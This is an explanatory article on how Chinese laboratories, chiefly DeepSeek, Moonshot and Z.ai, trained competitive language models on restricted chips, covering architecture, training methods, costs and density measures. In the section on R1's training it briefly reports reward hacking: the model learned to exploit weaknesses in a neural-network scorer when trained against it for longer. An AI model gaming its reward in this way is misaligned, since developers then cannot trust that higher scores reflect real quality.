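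The simulator is a three-dimensional virtual city in which many artificial agents interact. In this programme, an AI can be embodied in a close simulation of the world as well as in a robot. The developers feed the simulator data about individuals, groups and public services, and plan to test policies on its simulated population before anyone tries them on the real one. Zhu has mentioned using it to monitor population flows and give early warning of problems. According to Hannas and colleagues, the AI is also meant to learn from the human activity it helps to manage, improve, and then manage more of it.

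The developers said in June 2024 that the basic platform was complete, and it had reached version 1.0 by October. In March 2025 a BIGAI laboratory head said that the virtual society contained millions of people. That number measures the size of the simulation, not the intelligence of its agents. Better evidence would be a forecast about Wuhan that proved correct, or a skill that an agent learned in the simulator and could use outside it.

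The industrial platform is not much of an alternative to large models. One of its main facilities, Wuhan's AI Computing Center, hosts Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and other data with a claimed 100 billion parameters. In September 2024 the centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops, equal to only about 400 H100s if the figure refers to the precision usual in training. Some 300 companies shared that capacity. The city expected to have 30 exaflops across all its centres in 2025, equal to about 30,000 H100s on the same assumption. This would exceed DeepSeek's stock in mid-2026, but it is divided among several operators and many users.

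Embodied AI was a main theme of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where humanoid robots demonstrated picking and sorting. Zhu Konglin, a professor at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, supports the move towards AI that acts in the physical world but expects that making it reliable will raise technical and safety problems, according to *Deploying AI in the physical world poses new challenges, expert says* (China.org.cn, 2026).

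## How did DeepSeek train competitive models on restricted chips?

DeepSeek kept pursuing scaling and tried to make it cheaper. It released V2 in May 2024, V3 in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. The company trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have slowed chip-to-chip links. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's own engineers, reports that H800s in the same server exchange 400 gigabytes a second, against 900 for the H100.

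A training cluster can run short of computing power, memory or communication bandwidth, and a method that saves one often uses more of another. DeepSeek's engineers therefore designed the model and the software around the hardware they had.

### Mixture of experts

A language model is a stack of layers, 61 in V3. In each layer, a step called attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. The feed-forward blocks hold most of the parameters. In 58 of V3's layers, DeepSeek replaced the single large block with 257 small ones called experts. One expert processes every token, and a router picks eight of the other 256 for each token.

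The router chooses by comparing lists of numbers, or vectors. Each expert i has its own vector e_i, and the router multiplies this with the token's vector u to get a score between 0 and 1:

s_i = sigmoid(u · e_i)

The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The dimensions in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) imply that each expert has about 44 million parameters, so the experts make up about 656 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Only 37 billion are active for any one token.

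This design eases the arithmetic limit. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many operations different models need per training token. The table also shows each model's memory use per token of conversation, which depends on its attention design.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Operations per training token | Memory per token of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 155 billion | not given |
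| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 250 billion | 70 KB |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 72 billion | 72 billion | 394 billion | 328 KB |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 2,448 billion | 516 KB |

V3 needs about a tenth as many operations per token as Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. In DeepSeek's own tests, the V3 base model scored higher than Llama on the MMLU knowledge test (87.1% against 84.4%) and on competition mathematics problems (61.6% against 49.0%). Meta published Llama's design, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep theirs secret, so outsiders can't tell how V3 compared with their models in operations per token.

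A router can easily end up sending most tokens to a few experts. The chips holding those experts then fall behind while the others sit idle, and the rarely used experts learn little. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router picks. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus slightly for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

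On a model with 229 billion parameters, this change raised the score on a programming test from 40.2% to 46.3%, while the MMLU score fell from 68.3% to 67.2%. The gain seems to come from letting experts specialise, so that a passage of computer code can use different experts from a passage of history. The bonus itself may not be the reason, since small models reached the same error without it when the engineers applied a penalty to whole batches of text instead of single passages.

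Mixture of experts worsens the other two limits, memory and communication between chips. All 671 billion parameters must be in memory, although most are idle for any given token. At one byte each, they would fill more than eight H800s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Each token must also travel to the chips that hold its experts.

### Latent attention

Attention uses a lot of memory when a model answers users. For every token it has read or written, the model computes a key, which it uses to measure the token's relevance to later tokens, and a value, which carries the token's information. It stores both to avoid recomputing them. V3 has 128 attention heads that do this in parallel, and each head's key and value have 128 numbers each. Storing them all would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

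Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2, stores a compressed vector instead. A trained matrix turns the token's internal representation h, which has 7,168 numbers in V3, into a vector c with only 512. Two other matrices then reconstruct the keys and values for all the heads when the model needs them:

c = W_down h, keys = W_K c, values = W_V c

The model learns all three matrices during training, so it learns to keep what later tokens will need. It also stores 64 numbers that record the token's position, which brings the total to 576 per layer. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, each token takes 70,272 bytes, shown as 70 KB in the table. Full keys and values would take about 4 million bytes per token. A conversation of 128,000 tokens therefore needs 9 gigabytes with compression and 512 gigabytes without it.

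Few large models stored full keys and values by then. In Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, groups of attention heads share them, and V3 uses a fifth to a seventh as much memory for them as those models do. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with Liang Wenfeng, puts V2's memory use at 5% to 13% of the standard design's. V3's dimensions imply less than 2%, so the percentage depends heavily on the model used for comparison.

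The saving eases the memory limit mainly during inference, when the model writes an answer. The processor has to read the stored vectors again for each new token, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. With smaller vectors, it waits less and can serve more users at once. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens for V2, about one-seventh the price of Meta's Llama 3 70B and one-seventieth that of GPT-4 Turbo. Liang said in the interview that this price was slightly above cost. A young researcher had proposed the idea behind the smaller vectors, and a team spent months making it work.

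Latent attention makes the stored vectors smaller but doesn't reduce the number of earlier tokens the model has to attend to. DeepSeek later addressed that problem with sparse attention.

V3 also speeds up inference with a small extra layer that predicts the token after the next one. The main model checks this prediction while it produces its own next token. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of the predictions are right, which makes the model generate text 1.8 times as fast. The extra prediction also helped in training, apparently because the model learned more from each passage. In an experiment with a large model, the score on the programming test rose from 44.5% to 53.7%, although MMLU again fell by about a point.

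### Training with 8-bit numbers

Developers usually train language models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's multiplications, which in theory doubles their speed. An 8-bit number also takes half the memory and half the time to send, so this method eases all three limits. According to Zhao and colleagues, nobody had trained a large open model this way before.

Eight bits can represent only 256 different values. Software normally rescales each matrix so that its largest entry just fits the available range. If one entry is thousands of times larger than the rest, the smaller ones become zero or lose most of their precision. DeepSeek's engineers rescaled small groups of numbers separately, so that an outlier would affect only the precision of its own group. They used groups of 128 numbers for the data flowing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters.

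DeepSeek's engineers also found that the H800 loses precision when it multiplies matrices in 8-bit format. This requires adding up thousands of products, and the chip keeps only about 14 bits of precision as it adds them. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2%. The engineers therefore moved the running total to more precise 32-bit circuits after every 128 products. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision throughout.

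DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on two smaller models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, using roughly a trillion tokens. The prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training. DeepSeek did not repeat the comparison at V3's full size, where it would have cost as much as training the model itself. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies are not allowed to buy, have circuits for the group-by-group scaling that DeepSeek had to do in software.

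### Working around the slow links

V3's experts were spread over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly crossed between servers. Nvidia's modification to the H800 slowed only the links within a server. In practice, those links carry about 160 gigabytes a second in each direction, while the network between servers carries about 40 gigabytes a second per chip. DeepSeek compensated for the slowed links by giving every chip its own fast network card.

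The engineers also changed the model to suit the connections between chips. Without a limit, a token's eight experts could be in eight different servers, and the token would have to cross the network eight times. DeepSeek restricted the router to experts in at most four servers. A token crosses the network once for each server, and the links inside the server pass copies to the right chips. This halves the worst-case traffic between servers but slightly limits the router's choice of experts.

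Even so, communication took about as long as computation. If the chips had done one after the other, they would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, has each chip work on two batches at once. The chip runs one batch forward through the model to make predictions and the other backward to work out how the parameters should change. While it computes for one batch, the other batch's data moves between chips.

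The method hides the delay but still uses some of the hardware. DeepSeek assigned 20 of the H800's 132 processing units, about 15%, to moving data. DualPipe also needs two copies of some parameters. Zhao and colleagues reported that a training step took 19.9 seconds, including 2.1 seconds when chips were idle in the pipeline.

DeepSeek did not use tensor parallelism in training. This common technique divides each matrix among several chips, which then have to combine their partial results in every layer. The H800's slow links would have made this inefficient. The engineers could do without it because they had freed enough memory by using 8-bit storage and by recomputing some intermediate results instead of keeping them.

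None of this could give DeepSeek more chips. DeepSeek designed a network that could connect up to 16,384 processors, but Zhao and colleagues say the company deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

Slow links between chips are harder to work around when a user is waiting for an answer. Doing other work while data is in transit keeps the chips busy, but the user's next token doesn't arrive any sooner. Zhao and colleagues calculated the limit for V3. If each chip handles 32 tokens at a time, exchanging data for one batch takes 121 microseconds per layer. With two batches and 61 layers, that comes to 14.8 milliseconds per token, or at most 67 tokens a second. The theoretical limit would be about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 system, whose links are 18 times as fast as the network in this example. Both figures leave out other delays, but they show how much faster a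 reasoning model could respond on hardware that China cannot buy.

### How hard did the chips work?

The published figures allow a check on DeepSeek's account. By the 6ND rule, training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage, or 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds, so each H800 did about 343 trillion useful operations a second. Zhao and colleagues report that 432 trillion operations a second is 43.73% of the chip's 16-bit peak. The peak is therefore about 988 trillion, and the simple estimate of 343 trillion is 35% of it.

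The remaining difference comes from which operations are counted. The 6ND rule leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens. With the table's figure of 250 billion operations per token, the calculated speed rises to 386 trillion operations a second, or 39% of the peak. Zhao and colleagues get almost the same figure, 385 trillion, when they count only the comparisons the model needs. Their higher figure of 432 trillion includes comparisons with later tokens, which aren't needed to predict the next token.

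A well-run cluster reaches about 40% of its peak speed, so V3's utilization was not unusually high. V3's training run did most of its multiplications in 8 bits, for which the chips' peak speed is twice as high, and it reached only about 20% of that peak. Getting normal speed out of chips with slow links was an achievement, but most of V3's advantage over a model like Llama came from needing fewer operations.

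The calculation also makes the reported training time believable. Zhao and colleagues measured a training speed of 273 billion tokens a day on the full cluster. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, the same number the chip-hours imply. Outsiders can confirm the number of active parameters because DeepSeek released the model, but they have to trust the company on the number of tokens.

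### How R1 learned to reason

R1 began with an experiment called R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained the V3 base model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and training reinforces those that earn a reward. They gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic and told it to write out its reasoning before its answer, but gave it no worked solutions to imitate.

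A simple program awarded the rewards. For math problems, it compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for programming tasks, it ran the model's code on a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for marking off its reasoning in the required format. The developers avoided using a second neural network to score answers, because a model in training tends to find wrong answers that such a network scores highly. Retraining the second network would also have taken more compute.

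A reward is useful only in comparison with what the model could have expected. The standard method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to estimate that expectation, and this network is usually about as large as the model itself. DeepSeek used a cheaper method from its own *DeepSeekMath* (2024), called group relative policy optimisation. The model answers each question several times, and the software scores every answer against the average of its group:

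A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers (16 for R1-Zero), and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The software then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change these probabilities. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so the best questions are those it gets right only some of the time.

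Dropping the second network reduces both the memory and the computation that training needs. Most of the remaining computation goes into generating answers, so latent attention and the other savings in inference also reduced the chip time needed for this kind of training. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers to each question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The training took 101,000 chip-hours, which is a little over a minute of one chip's time per answer, including the time spent updating the model.

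During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the developers took the most common of many answers to each problem. The first version of the R1 paper gave 71.0% for single answers, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). The increase to 77.9% may come from a longer training run, since Guo and colleagues describe a jump after step 8,200, when they doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens.

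The model also came to write longer answers without being instructed to. It rechecked its work more often, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Reinforcement learning probably strengthened habits that the base model already had. Guo and colleagues note that V3's training text contained much mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, so the base model could already produce plausible attempts.

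Some of that text came from American models. Guo and colleagues say that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. They say they did not add such material on purpose. To the extent that it helped, V3 benefited from compute that OpenAI had paid for and that DeepSeek's chip-hours don't include.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the developers first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and trained the base model again on both sets. A final round of reinforcement learning included rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

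The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, and was slightly behind o1 in competitive programming. It did much worse than o1 on a test of obscure facts, scoring 30.1% against 47.0%. Making R1 more readable also lowered its score on China's 2024 mathematics olympiad for high schools, where it got 78.8% and R1-Zero got 88.1%.

DeepSeek ran these tests itself and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. The AIME result could be partly due to memorization, because the contest took place before V3's training data ended in July 2024. The developers removed passages that matched test questions word for word, but they concede that this misses paraphrases. The Chinese olympiad is better evidence because it took place after the training data ended, and R1-Zero did even better on it. All these scores are now outdated, since the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof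 of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpöge in November 2026.

Reinforcement learning of this kind works only where a program can check the answer. Guo and colleagues found no equally reliable reward for tasks such as writing. In the last round of training, they used a neural network to score answers for only 400 steps, because with longer training the model began to exploit weaknesses in the scoring.

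### What did the models cost?

DeepSeek puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. R1's cost became public only in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The January version had not included it, according to CTV News.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
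| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: adaptation to long texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training stages | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The last three stages add up to the $294,000 that many headlines gave as the price of R1. That sum covers only turning V3 into a reasoning model. The base model cost about another $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Reinforcement learning took only about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3, so anyone who already owned a model as good as V3 could add reasoning cheaply.

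DeepSeek presented the $5.576 million as only part of the cost of development. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments with designs, methods and data. In written testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, Gregory Allen of CSIS mentions hundreds of such experiments. He also says the figure excludes the later training stages, which is not quite right, since the report's cost table includes 5,000 GPU hours for them.

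Those 5,000 hours are an incomplete count. DeepSeek used examples from an early, internal version of R1 to help teach V3 to reason, and V3's training cost doesn't include the cost of training that model.

The experiments that DeepSeek described give a rough idea of the missing research costs. To test 8-bit training, the extra prediction and the new way of balancing experts, its engineers trained pairs of smaller models on 0.5 to 1.3 trillion tokens each. By the 6ND rule, these runs together took about a fifth as many operations as training V3, which would cost about $1 million at the same speed and price. Failed ideas and unpublished tests would add to this, but nobody outside the company knows how many there were.

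The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of collecting and preparing data, including pay for the annotators who checked some of R1's examples. The rental price covers 54 days of chip use, but DeepSeek owned its cluster and had to pay for it whether or not it was training V3.

Estimates of the hardware's cost are far higher. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, puts DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. According to CSIS, the estimate is based on anonymous industry sources, who said DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 of the older A100s. The server spending works out to about $27,000 per chip, so buying V3's 2,048 chips would have cost roughly $55 million.

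Some reports treated the $1.6 billion as the true cost of V3, which is as misleading as calling $5.576 million the cost of developing it. The $1.6 billion covers all of DeepSeek's and High-Flyer's chips, which the companies could use for years and for many purposes, including High-Flyer's trading. The two figures measure different things, so both could be correct.

The chip count behind the larger sum is doubtful. If an H20 counts as 15% of an H100, the listed chips come to about 24,500 H100-equivalents even without the A100s. Liang's reported figure for DeepSeek in July 2026 was only about 20,000, most of them new. High-Flyer may have owned many of the listed chips missing from Liang's figure, or one of the two accounts is wrong. ChinaTalk's figure of 50,000 chips of the H100's generation is not independent support, because it is a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis.

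DeepSeek had a reason to hide any H100s it owned, because selling them to China was illegal. CSIS cites Chinese press reports that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s. The Nature paper reports 512 H800s instead, and Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered them before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. V3's design also supports the company's account, because restricting the router to four servers and giving up 15% of each chip to move data would make much less sense on a cluster with faster links. DeepSeek could still have used other chips for experiments or for serving users.

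For V3 alone, The Decoder reports outside cost estimates from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The range is wide partly because the estimates include different things. Comparisons with American companies are difficult for the same reason. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that training its foundation models had cost much more than $100 million, without saying what that covered, while DeepSeek's figure covers only the successful training run.

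Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in the CSIS report that the final training run is a good measure of how efficiently a developer trained, though a poor guide to the cost of the whole project. By that measure, V3 was about ten times as efficient as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A model that needed as many operations per token as Llama would have cost about $52 million to train on the same text as V3, at V3's training speed and chip rental price.

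## Which compute-saving methods have Chinese laboratories developed since?

Since R1, Chinese laboratories have published methods that save compute at almost every stage of building and running a model, but only some of these let a laboratory train a larger model on the same chips. Halving the compute needed for training has the same effect on the next model as doubling the number of chips. Methods that reduce the compute needed to answer users lower prices, and they also free some of the chips that serve those users, unless usage rises in response.

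Cheaper inference also lowers the cost of reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating answers. Developers now spend more on this kind of training. The later training stages of DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, cost more than 10% as much as the main stage, compared with about 5% for R1.

### Sparse attention and very long texts

Since R1, DeepSeek has saved compute mainly on long texts. Latent attention had not reduced the number of comparisons between tokens, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a way to skip most of them.

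A small component, the lightning indexer, first scores every earlier token s for its relevance to the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σ_j w_j · ReLU(q_j · k_s)

Here k_s is a short vector for the earlier token, and the q_j are several short vectors for the current token, with weights w_j. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The model then applies full attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about one token in 60.

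To reduce the compute needed for inference, DeepSeek added the indexer to a finished model, V3.1-Terminus. The engineers froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to predict where full attention would concentrate. They then trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens to adapt it to attending only to the tokens the indexer selected. By the 6ND rule, this second stage took about 2 × 10^23 operations, or 6% of V3's main training.

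The answers apparently did not get worse. In November 2025 the old and new models had nearly the same rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. The new model scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long texts. But the indexer still has to score every earlier token in every layer. Each comparison takes little compute, but *IndexCache* (2026) points out that the total grows with the square of the text's length and becomes a significant part of the compute used for attention in long texts.

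The V4 models of 2026 reduce the number of items to score. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), some layers merge the stored vectors of every few tokens into one entry by a weighted average with learned weights. The indexer then selects among these entries instead of single tokens. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry and attend to all the entries, which gives the model a coarse view of the whole text. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since these usually matter most for the next word.

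V4 comes in two sizes, Pro and Flash. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's operations per token and 10% of its memory for stored vectors. For Flash, DeepSeek's paper gives 10% of the operations and 7% of the memory, though Huxiu reports the memory figure as 10%. At V3's 70 KB per token, a million tokens would fill 70 of an H800's 80 gigabytes, so cutting that to a tenth lets one chip hold several conversations of that length instead of one.

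The comparison somewhat overstates V4's advantage, because DeepSeek built V3.2 for texts of up to 128,000 tokens, not a million. The saving is smaller for a short chat, where attention makes up little of the computation. V4-Pro also has 49 billion active parameters, compared with V3.2's 37 billion, so it should need more operations per token than V3.2 for very short prompts.

DeepSeek also stores the parameters of V4's experts as 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. Rounding a finished model so coarsely would damage it, so the engineers had the model work with rounded parameters in the later stages of training, and it learned to tolerate the errors. Just holding V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters at 8 bits would take about 20 H800s, and storing the experts at 4 bits cuts that nearly in half. The arithmetic is no faster, because existing chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one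 at the same peak speed as two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek estimates that future hardware could do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

A lower price per token does not always make answers cheaper, because a model may write more tokens per answer. In June 2026 the Beijing company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, charged about the same price per token for its new model GLM-5.2 as for its predecessor, GLM-5.1. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher but wrote about 65% more tokens per test task, 43,000 compared with 26,000.

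### Muon and learning more from each token

The clearest saving in training comes from a better optimiser, the procedure that decides how far to change each parameter after a batch of text. The usual optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately according to its recent history. Muon, which Keller Jordan and other researchers outside China introduced in 2024, updates a whole matrix of parameters together.

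Any matrix M of proposed changes can be written as UΣV^T, where U and V contain independent directions and Σ contains the strength of the change in each direction. A few directions tend to be much stronger than the rest. Muon sets all the strengths to 1 and applies UV^T, so the model also learns from the weaker directions.

Computing U and V exactly would take too long. Muon instead repeats a step that uses only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do well:

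M → aM + b(MM^T)M + c(MM^T)²M

This changes each strength σ to aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵ and leaves the directions unchanged. With the usual constants (3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315), a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one step, 0.99 after two and 0.71 after three, because these constants raise small values quickly but don't make them converge. For V4, DeepSeek runs eight such steps and then two with gentler constants (2, −1.5 and 0.5), which would take 0.71 to 0.97 and then to 1.00.

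Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, showed how to use Muon in large models. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) added weight decay to Muon, which steadily shrinks parameters so that they cannot grow without limit, and rescaled the updates for matrices of different shapes. In their scaling experiments, Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same prediction error.

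Other researchers partly confirmed the saving. *Muon* (2025) tested models with latent attention and mixtures of experts, and found that Muon reached a given error with 48% to 52% of AdamW's operations. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Its result was more modest, with Muon matching or beating AdamW on benchmarks. Muon's advantage grew when the developers processed more text per update, which helps on big clusters because more chips can work in parallel. Even these runs used only about 5 × 10^22 operations, less than a sixtieth of V3's training, and nobody has published a direct comparison at full scale.

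Muon's extra matrix multiplications slow training only slightly. When Nvidia trained Moonshot's Kimi K2 design on 256 of its newest chips, each chip did 1,029 trillion useful operations a second with Muon, 2% fewer than the 1,051 trillion it did with AdamW.

Kimi K2, released in July 2025, was the first very large test of Muon. It has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that training with Muon became prone to instability at this scale. Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, scales back the matrices that produce attention scores when those scores grow too large, and the run finished without any sudden jumps in error. Moonshot also wanted more learning from each token because good human-written text is becoming scarce, a shortage that more chips would not solve.

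Moonshot claims that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has about 2.5 times K2's "overall scaling efficiency", which it credits to a combination of a new attention design, sparser experts, and better data and training recipes (Kimi, 2026). *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* interprets this efficiency as the improvement obtained from a given amount of training compute. K2 already used Muon, so the gain would come on top of Muon's. But Moonshot does not explain in the announcement how it measured the gain. Multiplying it by Muon's twofold saving to get a fivefold one would combine a company's summary of its own progress with the result of a controlled experiment.

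The laboratories have mostly used their savings to train bigger models. The last column below applies the 6ND rule to the published figures.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
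| GLM-5 (2026) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

Training V4-Pro took about three times as many operations as training V3, which would have taken more than five months on V3's cluster at the same speed. K3 continues the trend. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), it has 104 billion active parameters, more than three times as many as K2.

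V4-Flash is better evidence of a training saving. In DeepSeek's own tests, its base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks, although it took only about 70% as many operations to train. Muon, which DeepSeek adopted for V4, accounts for some of the improvement, but the company changed the data and the design at the same time. DeepSeek also trained Flash on more than twice as much text as V3, which is practical only because so few of Flash's parameters are active.

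### GLM-5.4 runs some layers twice

Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026 and said that the model, which has 750 billion parameters, matches the intelligence of models with two to three trillion. GLM-5.4 is a loop transformer, which sends each token through some of its layers more than once. According to *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026), a token passes once through the first 26 layers, twice through the next 28, and once through the last 24.

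This design saves memory but uses more compute. The model has 78 layers but performs as much computation as 106, so if all layers require about the same amount of arithmetic, each token takes about 36% more than in an ordinary model of the same size. Mixtures of experts, by contrast, add parameters without adding much arithmetic. Z.ai argues that long chains of reasoning and large software projects need more computation per token rather than more stored knowledge.

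Looped models trained from scratch have tended to do worse than ordinary ones with the same training budget, so Z.ai converted its finished GLM-5 model through further training. At first, the numbers inside the model grew with each pass until later layers received inputs unlike those they were trained on. The developers added a gate that controls how much of the new result to keep for each token and pass. A full second set of stored vectors would have doubled the memory needed, so the second pass reuses the ones selected in the first, plus a window of 128 recent tokens.

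Z.ai has published controlled results only for a 30-billion-parameter model, which it trained with and without the loop. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 19.2 | 30.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 47.6 | 56.3 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 40.3 | 47.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (professional knowledge) | 71.7 | 75.1 |
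| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.2 | 53.5 |

The looped version had about 10% more training compute, which could explain part of the gain but probably not an 11-point rise in mathematics. Its answers were 2% to 15% shorter, but if the small model loops the same share of its layers as the large one, each answer still took roughly 15% to 35% more computation.

None of this supports the comparison with models of two to three trillion parameters. Z.ai has released no benchmark scores for GLM-5.4 itself. It has released only a chart on which GLM-5.4 wins 51% of comparisons with GLM-5.3 and loses 23%, without describing the tasks or the judges. Maier also cites an outside coding test in which the model took about four times as long as a competitor at its highest reasoning setting. Z.ai does not seem to regard the loop as a replacement for size, since its delayed next flagship has about three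 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times.

### The densing law

Z.ai's claim, that a model performs like one about three or four times its size, is an example of what researchers at Tsinghua University call capability density. Xiao Chaojun, Liu Zhiyuan and colleagues proposed the measure in December 2024:

density = N_eff / N

N is a model's actual number of parameters, and N_eff is the number a reference model would need to get the same benchmark scores. To estimate N_eff, the researchers trained several small reference models and fitted two curves. One relates size to prediction error, as in the scaling law, and the other relates prediction error to benchmark scores. They then used the curves in reverse to convert a model's scores into N_eff. A model with 3 billion parameters that scores like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 4.

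The densing law is their finding that the highest density among open models has grown exponentially since 2023. The estimated doubling time was about 3.3 months in the first version of the paper and 3.5 months in the version that Nature Machine Intelligence published in 2025. At the slower rate, a model could match the performance of one released a year earlier while using less than a tenth as many parameters.

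Chinese developers can use the densing law as an alternative to the scaling law for judging progress, since a laboratory with few chips can lead in density without building the largest model. The two laws are compatible because the scaling law describes what more resources achieve with the same methods, while the densing law describes how quickly better methods reduce the model size needed for the same scores.

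But density counts parameters, not compute. Alibaba trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, about 130 times the number given by the Chinchilla rule of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The extra training made it a much better small model and raised its density, but increased the number of operations by the same factor. Laboratories also often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, and density leaves out the compute used for the larger model. A rising density is therefore good evidence that inference takes less compute, but weak evidence of how large a model a laboratory has the compute to train.

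Using benchmarks introduces other errors. Test questions in the training data inflate scores, as may have happened with R1's AIME result. Near the top of a test's range, the fitted curve is almost flat, so one more correct answer can add billions to N_eff.

Measured density also depends on the choice of tests. V4-Flash nearly matches V4-Pro on reasoning tests when it can write longer answers, but falls behind on factual knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its smaller size. Flash would look several times as dense as Pro if judged by mathematics alone. For mixture-of-experts models, it is also unclear which parameters to count. V4-Pro's density is 33 times higher if N includes only the active parameters than if it includes all of them.

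### How latent attention spread

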